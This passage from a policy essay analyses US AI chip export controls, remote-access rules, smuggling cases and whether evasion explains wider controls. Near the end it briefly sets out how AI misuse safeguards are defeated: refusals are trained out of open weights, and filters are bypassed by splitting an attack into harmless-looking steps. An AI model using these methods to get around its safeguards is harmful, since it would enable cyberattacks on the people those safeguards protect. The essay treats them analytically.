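### A substitute for broader bans

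Tracking could also make chip exports freer. If the US refuses to sell chips to a country because it can't tell whether they will stay there, a reliable location check would weaken that reason. AI Frontiers suggests that tracking could help American companies sell to "swing states", countries on good terms with both the US and China. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called for a "trust but verify" approach to diversion while the administration was preparing to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

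There is a precedent for tying chip exports to location verification. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a scheme in which BIS approved data center operators in advance if they could verify that chips had not left the intended country. BIS named delay-based location checks as one way to do so. A separate exception let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 advanced chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license. The proposal treats that exception as a gap in the controls and favors making more export permissions depend on verification.

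An honest buyer, such as a cloud company in Malaysia, might gladly run Nvidia's software if it could then buy chips without waiting for a license. The US would give up some control before the sale for better information afterward. But the US would have less room for error, because a chip that disappeared after an unlicensed sale would be hard to recover.

So far the government has added tracking without giving up other controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement. But BIS had not been enforcing that requirement, and the new rule also removed the 1,700-chip exception and the advance approvals for data centers. It added license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. In the first five countries, certain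 companies with US ties are exempt, but accepting tracking does not qualify a buyer for the exception.

Congress is combining the measures in the same way. The defense package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, supports both that ban and a tag on every chip that leaves the United States. Tracking could replace broader limits only if some of their supporters were satisfied with tracking alone, like the voters in Volokh's model who want a strict ban only if they can't have a light one. BIS could encourage this by giving buyers of tracked chips faster approval or a license exemption.

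## Checking who buys chips and who rents computing power

A location check would probably have found nothing wrong with the chips that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used in Indonesia. In autumn 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had rented servers there to get access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips it could not legally buy. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article that relays the report, values the deal at up to $100 million and adds that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, faced similar allegations about models they had trained in Southeast Asian data centers.

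A limit on chip shipments leaves this gap because only data has to cross the border. The company sends its code and training data to the data center and downloads the finished model's parameters.

BIS long treated such services as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its reasoning that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had relied on this view for nearly twenty years. Like the driver's floppy hat, renting was therefore evasion mainly in Volokh's broad sense.

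Renting is also less secure for the customer than smuggling, because a data center can cut off access within minutes, while a smuggled chip is hard to recall. A US official who had to choose might therefore prefer that Chinese companies rent chips abroad than smuggle them, as long as someone knew who the customers were.

### Earlier attempts to identify cloud customers

The first attempt to check who rents computing power was aimed at hackers, not chip exports. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The hackers rented American servers, attacked American targets from them, and moved on before investigators could identify them.

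Three years later, in January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to establish who each foreign customer was and who owned it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the main basis for the second duty. He left the 2021 order in force, but without a final rule it imposed no duties on cloud companies. Even a final rule would probably not have covered INF Tech, which rented from an Indonesian operator rather than an American cloud company.

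BIS tried warnings next. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement from May 2025 about data centers that train AI models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS told exporters to treat such work as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A red flag requires the exporter to investigate before selling, but it does not ban ordinary commercial work.

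A year later BIS confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a license to obtain advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about this. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy a chip, but the requirements for renting one were less clear.

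Congress has considered changing the law through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licenses for remote use of controlled items and impose penalties for violations. The House passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. The House passed another on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when BIS acted on its own in November. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act, part of the pending defense package, contains similar provisions.

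A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy."

### The rule of November 2026

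The rule that BIS released on 16 November took effect three days later. It is meant to ensure that companies cannot get around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries, according to a Commerce Department statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which let it take effect without the usual public comments beforehand. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

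The rule sets three license requirements for chips and the servers that contain them. The table shows when each applies and its main exception.

| Where it applies | When a license is necessary | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers worldwide | The supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from listed countries more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Computing used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it to BIS |
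| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Covered chips go to or move within the country | Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the US, if the supplier reports monthly |
| United Arab Emirates | Covered chips go to or move within the country | Transactions involving only certain preapproved companies |

The countries listed for the worldwide requirement are Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the full list. Like the October 2023 rule, the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies from these countries.

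Under US export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the new rule uses this definition. A supplier therefore can't avoid the license requirement just by lacking proof.

### The threshold in chips

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 750 H100s, the same figure that The Vanguard (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

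It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. INF Tech reportedly rented 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which works out to 72 processors each. At a TPP of roughly 40,000 per processor, one system has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so four fall just below the threshold and five exceed it. All 32 together had a TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a low-volume order without a license. But 750 H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s, could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, not counting the experiments that led up to the run. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training V3 in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s.

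An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two of its own sites. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites connected to operate as a single pooled resource. If a Chinese company uses 400 H100s at one linked site and 400 at another, the total of 800 exceeds the limit.

The definition does not seem to cover a customer who splits its work across several sites. If the company rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and ran separate experiments on each group, no site would reach the threshold. The company could do a good deal of research this way, but it could not easily train one very large model, because chips at different sites would have to exchange data constantly.

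### Duties passed from exporter to operator

BIS has limited means to inspect data centers abroad, so it requires their suppliers to question them. An exporter must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, and whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. The exporter must also keep records of the answers.

If the data center can't or won't answer, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise BIS will presume the exporter knew of a prohibited use. This gives the data center a strong reason to check its customers, because a supplier who can't get answers may not sell to it.

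The duties continue after delivery. An exporter who ships chips without a license has to tell the recipient that later serving a Chinese company above the threshold will require a license. Suppose a data center in Germany buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. BIS would treat that change of use as a transfer within Germany, which requires a license even though the chips haven't moved. The German operator would also need a license if it had bought the chips secondhand. The requirement also covers American companies that run data centers abroad.

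Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that an operator who continues serving them without one could face restrictions on future exports. This threat matters less to an operator who plans to close their data center than to one who will need newer chips in a few years.

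BIS also claims that some of these deals were already illegal. It says an older control covers any data center where a Chinese company bought the chips or uses more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as writing that this control "has never been limited" to sales in which the Chinese company itself receives the chips. BIS advises companies that have violated the control to report themselves. Its reading of the control may seem hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that providing computing capacity is not an export.

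Nvidia had set a similar limit earlier in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, the company told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from customers outside China. But an operator with 10,000 H100s could meet this condition and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold.

### New licenses for countries on the smuggling routes

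The country requirements concern smuggling more than renting. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It will decide on each application individually, looking at the country's export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement. BIS can add countries later. The Commerce Department also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard.

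The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said the country's data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A US limit on chips can therefore also lead to new record-keeping under foreign law.

The exemption for American companies also produces records. For each shipment, the supplier must report the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review. They will give BIS a running list of who received which chips, including reports from companies it doesn't suspect. The list could also start a cost-lowering slope.

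It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate cloud services. To try to avoid this problem, the rule regulates what owners do with their chips. If a court decided that BIS was really regulating a service, it could strike down the worldwide requirement but leave the country licenses in place. Congress could reduce the doubt by passing the remote-access provisions now in the defense package.

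### What an ownership check misses

Suppose three citizens of Singapore own a company that rents 2,000 H100s in Europe. An ownership check would find nothing wrong, whether the company is training a model to sell to hospitals or has a contract to train one for a firm in Shenzhen and send it the parameters.

The second arrangement needs a license, because BIS extended the rule to customers who train models for companies in the listed countries or supply models to them. But the company's ownership records are the same in both cases, so Katten advises data centers to ask customers how they plan to use the chips, and to write contracts that ban prohibited uses and resale and include a right to audit. A dishonest customer can still give a false answer, as the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly did on its paperwork.

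The exception for recommendation systems has a similar problem. A Chinese online retailer may rent any number of chips to rank products for its shoppers, but not to generate text, images or video. The same chips can do both, a retailer might well want both, and the customer's name and ownership don't show which it is doing. Katten also found that BIS contradicted itself about this exception, since the introduction to the rule suggests these companies will need a license after 90 days.

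Banks have had to deal with hidden customers for much longer. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made US banks verify the identity of anyone who opened an account. Criminals could still open accounts in a company's name, so from 2018 banks also had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, and someone who controlled it. A law passed in 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury Department. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all American companies from this reporting, citing the burden on small businesses, but kept the requirement for foreign ones. Banks still had to ask corporate customers who owned them. Until 2021 this looks much like an enforcement-need slope, because criminals used shell companies to get around each check, which gave lawmakers a reason to add the next. The Treasury retreated on the rule that covered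 millions of ordinary businesses. Chip and cloud checks affect far fewer companies, many of them foreign, so a similar retreat seems less likely.

### From checking customers to monitoring their work

If ownership checks leave the Singapore company's contract undetected, the obvious next step is to look at what its chips are computing. In Volokh's model, no check on renters would be position 0, an ownership check would be A, and monitoring the computing work would be B. The November rule does not require such monitoring, but two of its provisions, on go-betweens and on recommendation systems, depend on facts that an operator may be able to confirm only by examining the work.

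How much privacy monitoring costs depends on what the operator examines, as the table shows.

| What the operator examines | What it can learn | What an honest customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Who is behind the account | The names of its owners |
| Chip hours, power use and network traffic | The size of a job, and often whether it trains a model or runs a finished one | The timing and scale of its work |
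| Code, data or the finished model | Part of what the model is for | Trade secrets, and perhaps patients' or clients' data |

Operators already have most of the information in the second row, because they need it to send bills and keep the machines running. The information in the third row is much harder for them to get, because many customers rent chips on the understanding that the operator won't look at their data, and the H100 can encrypt a job so that the operator can't read it.

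Critics of heavy controls on computing power argue that nobody knows how to identify dangerous uses while keeping everyone else's work private. Some of them contrast chips with uranium, which advocates of controls often cite as a precedent. Uranium has two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure that it goes to power plants without watching what anyone does with the electricity. An AI chip is more like the electricity, since it can serve almost any purpose, so an inspector has to look at what its users are doing to find out whether someone is misusing it.

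The difficulty is partly technical. A chip multiplies and adds in the same way whether it is running a model that designs vaccines or one that designs pathogens. The two uses differ in the data, the instructions and what people do with the results, which customers most want to keep private.

The critics also worry that whoever ran a strict monitoring system would have great power over an important resource, and that a government could abuse that power to watch or punish its opponents. Some of these critics accept export controls and customer checks but object to going further and monitoring what everyone computes.

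Researchers who study the governance of computing power have replied that monitoring can be limited to very large jobs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check large training runs. A chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model, and an inspector could later test whether training that way produces the saved snapshots. The design would not affect consumer devices and would keep developers' models and data confidential. Shavit also listed technical problems that researchers would have to solve before it could work.

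A simpler proposal relies on the information in the second row of the table. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud companies could use this information to tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the job had used, without reading the customer's code or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that controls on computing power could threaten privacy and concentrate power. It recommended exempting small-scale computing and using methods that protect privacy.

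These replies answer much of the objection as it applies to ordinary users. A university lab that rents eight H100s uses about 1 percent of the computing power at which the November rule applies, so enforcing that threshold wouldn't require monitoring the lab's work. The ownership check is less selective, because an exporter has to ask about all of a data center's customers to find the few that matter.

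They do less to answer the claim about dangerous uses. Knowing that a job is a large training run does not reveal whether the Singapore company is working for hospitals or for a firm in Shenzhen. If Shavit's method worked, it could show what data went into a model, but not who had ordered the model. Some harmful uses also need few chips, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

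A size limit may also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a run that takes 750 H100s today would take about 94 in three years. To keep catching such runs, a government would have to lower the limit, and the rule would then cover more ordinary customers.

If ownership checks fail, regulators could require a license for any large rental in a country where go-betweens are common, whoever the customer is, rather than monitor computation. BIS took a similar approach to smuggling in 2023 and 2026, when it required licenses for whole countries instead of trying to tell honest buyers from dishonest ones. A licensing rule would turn away more legitimate business than monitoring, but nobody would have to look at a customer's data to enforce it.

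## Whether evasion explains the growth of the chip controls

In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries where it saw a high risk of diversion. An enforcement-need slope would produce a rule like that, but so could other causes. If evasion is the cause, wider rules should follow evidence that people are evading the narrower ones, and supporters of the wider rules should cite that evidence. Some opponents of strict controls should also come to accept them because they saw others evade weaker ones. This last prediction is the most useful test, because a lawmaker who always wanted strict controls will cite smuggling whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

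### The reasons lawmakers give

Supporters of wider rules do cite evasion. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by raising smuggling, purchases through third countries and remote access. If advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

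Some lawmakers had also lost confidence in Nvidia's ability to police its own sales. After the company's general counsel spoke privately to House members, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip company. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that other members left with similar doubts.

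In March 2026, soon after the Super Micro charges became public, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren used smuggling to argue for a broader measure. They asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter to consider pausing all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. A pause would have mainly affected buyers who had applied for licenses as required, whereas the Super Micro defendants had allegedly hidden the real destination.

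As a second reason, Banks and Warren cited Huang's 2025 assurance to lawmakers that Nvidia's customers watched themselves carefully. The senators called this and other company statements "materially false or misleading" and wanted Commerce to reconsider any licensing decision that had relied on such statements. Nvidia said it had known nothing of the scheme and complied strictly with the rules. Commerce defended the licensed sales.

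The letter fits the prediction that supporters will cite evasion, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their position. In 2025, Banks had already sponsored a bill to limit chip sales to China.

### Who changed sides

Roll-call votes are little help in identifying legislators who came to support wider chip controls after the Super Micro charges. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act overwhelmingly two months before the charges, so few opponents were left to convert. Congressional leaders later settled on three chip bills for the defense package in private negotiations, which produce no roll call.

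Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said that his colleagues' support had grown. But he attributed this to the November scandal over Nvidia, according to Infobae, and he was promoting his own bill.

Nvidia's change of position is better documented. In July 2026 the company warned that the remote-access bill could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In October it described the known diversion as very small compared with the computing capacity China already had. In early November, The Information named Nvidia as one of the strongest lobbyists against limits on remote access, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

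On 30 November Nvidia announced that it was applying the new remote-access rules worldwide. It also backed legislation to give those rules a firmer legal basis, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company expressing "confidence in Congress" to help decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many.

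Huang's own account also changed. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" to China, a claim that senators repeatedly put to him, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. At the hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

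Nvidia seems unlikely to belong to Volokh's group 2, which would require it to prefer free sales to strict enforcement, and strict enforcement to a flouted limit. Nvidia gets paid for a chip even if someone later diverts it, so a leaky limit costs it less than a strict one until the leak becomes a political problem. The timing of Nvidia's positions also suggests political pressure. Its trade association opposed the tracking bill in the same month that the Super Micro charges became public, and the company endorsed limits set by Congress only the day before Huang's closed-door interview with House members.

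Before Huang resigned on 12 November, Nvidia had already told cloud companies in Southeast Asia to accept tracking if they wanted to become official partners, so the threat of losing a chief executive can't explain all of Nvidia's tightening.

The White House may be another convert. It supported Nvidia's campaign against Banks's bill in 2025, but by November 2026 it had added provisions on foreign data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, according to Mast. The Korea Times article reported at the time that the administration had not endorsed the three bills. Asked about a dispute among his officials over China, President Trump said that being friendly and having "a blowup" were both acceptable, according to The Business Times. He didn't sound as if he had come to dislike evasion of the rules more than strict rules.

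There may be few voters of that kind in Congress, because hardly anyone there wants to sell China everything. Warren told the hearing she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. If nearly everyone wants to prevent that, evasion can still widen the rules, and more simply than Volokh describes. Lawmakers who thought sales limits would be enough see chips reaching China and conclude that they need something more. They only have to keep wanting the result, like the government in Mises's milk example, and don't have to prefer no rule to a weak one. If converts are scarce, that therefore counts against Volokh's voting mechanism more than against evasion as a cause.

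### People who wanted more from the start

Many supporters of the 2026 bills had wanted strict controls for some time. Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act ten months before the Super Micro charges, and the AI Overwatch Act is Banks's second attempt to restrict sales to China through a defense bill. Smuggling gave these senators useful evidence for a position they already held.

A clearer example is Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, its Singapore customer, when he urged Congress to pass his Match Act. The bill covers the sale and maintenance of chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and colleagues point out that it would not directly restrict Nvidia's chip sales, so it would not have prevented any smuggling by Megaspeed.

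But long-standing support can't explain why the bills advanced when they did. Banks was just as determined in 2025, when he lost. Something must have brought other people to his side or weakened his opponents.

### The military value of AI

The American Action Forum, a policy research group, attributes the expansion of the controls largely to AI's growing role in military and cyber power. On this view, the government would have widened them even if every buyer had obeyed the existing rules. It did restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 because of their cyber abilities and a reported way around their safeguards, both unrelated to chip smuggling.

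The government added license requirements for Thailand and Brazil, and questions about who owns a data center's customers, because of particular routes around the earlier rules. AI's military value is a good reason to want controls, but it doesn't explain those specific measures. The two explanations also reinforce each other, since the more an official thinks advanced chips could help China's military, the more reason that official has to worry about each smuggled chip.

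### Rival departments

A shift of power within the government may explain part of the change in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. BIS is part of Commerce, yet it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

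The day before the rule came out, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* also cites a New York Times report alleging that Lutnick had tried to weaken the chip restrictions. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments credited Commerce's work under Lutnick for the progress of the Megaspeed investigation.

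The rules could have widened without anyone changing their mind if officials who already favored stricter rules took over the policy. But those officials still had to give a reason, and they set out to close a gap that Chinese companies were using.

### Megaspeed and the November crisis

Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. In October 2025 the New York Times reported allegations that it had made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China. Nvidia denied at the time that Megaspeed had ties to China.

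US officials were already investigating Megaspeed. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

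The crisis of November 2026 began with reports about Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded, and Huang later testified that he had not believed them and had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Trump said he had pressed the board to reinstate him.

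BIS released its rule four days after the resignation. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang and Nvidia had been "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the revelations had put that argument in doubt. This mechanism differs from an enforcement-need slope, because the crisis discredited the best-known opponent of strict controls regardless of how much smuggling there was. Trump was also about to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, and had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings, so the rule may have been partly a bargaining move.

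The allegations against Megaspeed had been public for 13 months by then, so they weren't enough on their own to produce the rule, but they may still have been necessary. Without an open investigation into diverted chips, Huang's connection with a customer might have remained a problem for Nvidia's board, and it is hard to see why the government would have responded with licenses for data centers.

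By some measures, enforcement had also improved before the crisis. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that a crackdown had pushed the price in China of a smuggled server with Nvidia's B300 chips to about $1 million, nearly double the US list price. The high price suggests that smugglers were finding it harder to get servers through, but it also gives them more reason to try. In the earlier example, a 100 percent premium made smuggling profitable unless the authorities caught about 48 percent of shipments.

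### Loosening in spite of evasion

The strongest evidence against a simple enforcement-need account is that the government loosened several controls in 2025 while evidence of diversion was growing. The table compares the two.

| Period | Evidence of evasion | What happened to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2025 | BIS investigates Megaspeed; agents arrest two people in California | Commerce says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule; the government allows H20 sales again |
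| October to December 2025 | The Megaspeed allegations become public | The government approves H200 licenses; Congress drops the Gain AI Act |
| January to March 2026 | Prosecutors announce the Super Micro charges | The House passes the remote-access bill; a House committee passes the Chip Security Act; H200 licenses remain |
| October to December 2026 | A Super Micro defendant pleads guilty; new reports appear about Megaspeed | BIS widens its rules; leaders add three bills to the defense package |

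Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It promised a replacement but issued none until November 2026. In the meantime, according to The Business Times, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used. In Volokh's terms, the government gave up a version of B, the wider rule, before trying it, and went back to A, the narrower rule, which it knew people were evading.

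The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, then allowed them that summer after Huang lobbied the president. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) quotes Lutnick's explanation that the US should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal a strategic mistake. China then told its companies not to buy the chip.

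In August 2025, federal agents arrested two people accused of sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. Strohm and Shepard also report, in *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*, that the administration was exploring ways to track chips. It was therefore considering stricter enforcement while allowing more sales. The two policies are compatible, since a government can allow sales of a weaker chip to China and still try to keep the strongest ones out.

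Evasion can also support an argument for loosening the controls. The Phenomenal World article describes a dilemma for defenders of the controls after DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. Either DeepSeek had obeyed the controls and they hadn't kept China from making progress, or it had used smuggled chips and they hadn't kept chips out. The article also attributes to Lutnick and David Sacks the view that ineffective controls simply cost American companies sales.

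The dilemma leaves out the possibility that controls slow China without stopping it, which is what the American Action Forum thinks they can realistically do. Still, the dilemma shows why evasion need not push policy toward B. An official who believes no rule will keep chips out of China has good reason to return to 0, as lawmakers did with Prohibition and the encryption controls.

The H200 licenses went further than the H20 reversal. In December 2025 the government let Nvidia apply to sell Chinese customers the H200, a more powerful chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. The Banks-Warren letter did not end these sales. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped making them, according to Eastland, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region over the previous three months.

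Congress backed away from tighter controls too. Banks's Gain AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Leaders removed it from the 2025 defense package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang, who had just said that American companies should get the best chips, replied that he didn't know the bill's details.

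### Which steps evasion explains

The evidence suggests that evasion is one cause of the wider rules, but not that it widens them whenever a limit fails. Evasion explains the content of some of the rules much better than their timing.

| Step | How well evasion explains it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule | Well | BIS identified the workarounds and routes it wanted to close |
| Dropping the Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Not at all | The government abandoned a broader rule during investigations into diversion |
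| H20 and H200 sales, 2025 | Poorly | Officials wanted sales and influence, though leaky controls helped their argument |
| Chip Security Act | Fairly well | It targets diverted chips, but its sponsors supported it before the largest case |
| November 2026 rule | Well for its content, poorly for its timing | It covers known routes, but BIS released it during a political crisis |
| AI Overwatch Act | Only in part | Its remote-access provisions address evasion, but its main ban does not |
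| Match Act | Mostly poorly | It is meant to keep China from making its own chips |

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. The Trump administration already opposes selling Blackwells to China, so at first the ban would mainly turn a policy into law. The ban responds more directly to the H200 licenses than to smuggling, since those licenses showed how easily an administration could change its mind, and the ban would not help anyone find smuggled chips.

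The Match Act would direct US officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply American controls abroad. One part responds to evasion by stopping restricted companies from buying equipment through subsidiaries or front companies. The rest is closer to the December 2024 controls, which treated China's own chip production as a substitute for American sales. Negotiators have softened one provision that would have banned foreign companies such as ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from servicing restricted machines already in China. The companies could now do so with US permission.

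In Volokh's model, B stays in place only if it is hard to reverse once it passes, and the chip controls have been fairly easy to reverse. The Commerce Department can tighten or loosen most of them without asking Congress, so Nvidia needed to persuade only a president and a few officials to get H20 sales restored. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing such changes. If it passes, a future president would find it harder to loosen the rules, even if the smuggling had stopped.

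## The argument that AI attackers force defenders to deploy stronger AI

The US government loosened its chip controls in 2025 even as evidence of smuggling grew. A hospital that faces attackers with AI may have less choice. According to one line of argument in computer security, once attackers have strong AI, defenders must deploy AI of similar strength, even if they would rather nobody had it. The argument has five premises:

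1. Nobody can keep capable attack models away from attackers.
2. Defenders without AI cannot match the speed and number of AI-driven attacks.
3. Defensive AI of similar strength closes the gap.
4. No cheaper defense closes it.
5. Deploying such AI is less risky than going without it.

If all five are true, defenders should deploy the AI, but that is only one step. It becomes a slope only if deployment also helps pay for stronger models and spreads the capability to more people. Attackers then get better AI, and defenders face the same choice again.

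Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue for the first three premises. An agent here is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that researchers who build attacking agents also cite preparing defenders as their main motive, and often add that their prototypes are too weak for real misuse. That becomes less reassuring as the prototypes improve.

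### Why attackers would get strong AI and use it

Zhuo and colleagues review the ways developers try to prevent misuse and find a weakness in each. Developers can filter malware out of the training data, but a model finds software flaws mainly through its general ability to reason about code. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has its parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Access controls don't restrict open-weight models, and even a closed model may leak, or someone may build an equivalent.

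These weaknesses don't show that attackers will have the best models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a British and American government assessment from July 2026 in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models on a simulated attack. Still, perhaps nobody can keep a given capability from attackers for long.

The effect of withholding a release depends on how long attackers and defenders each take to find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each side finds one at its own rate. In this model, withholding the original gives more time with the capability to the side that finds a substitute sooner on average.

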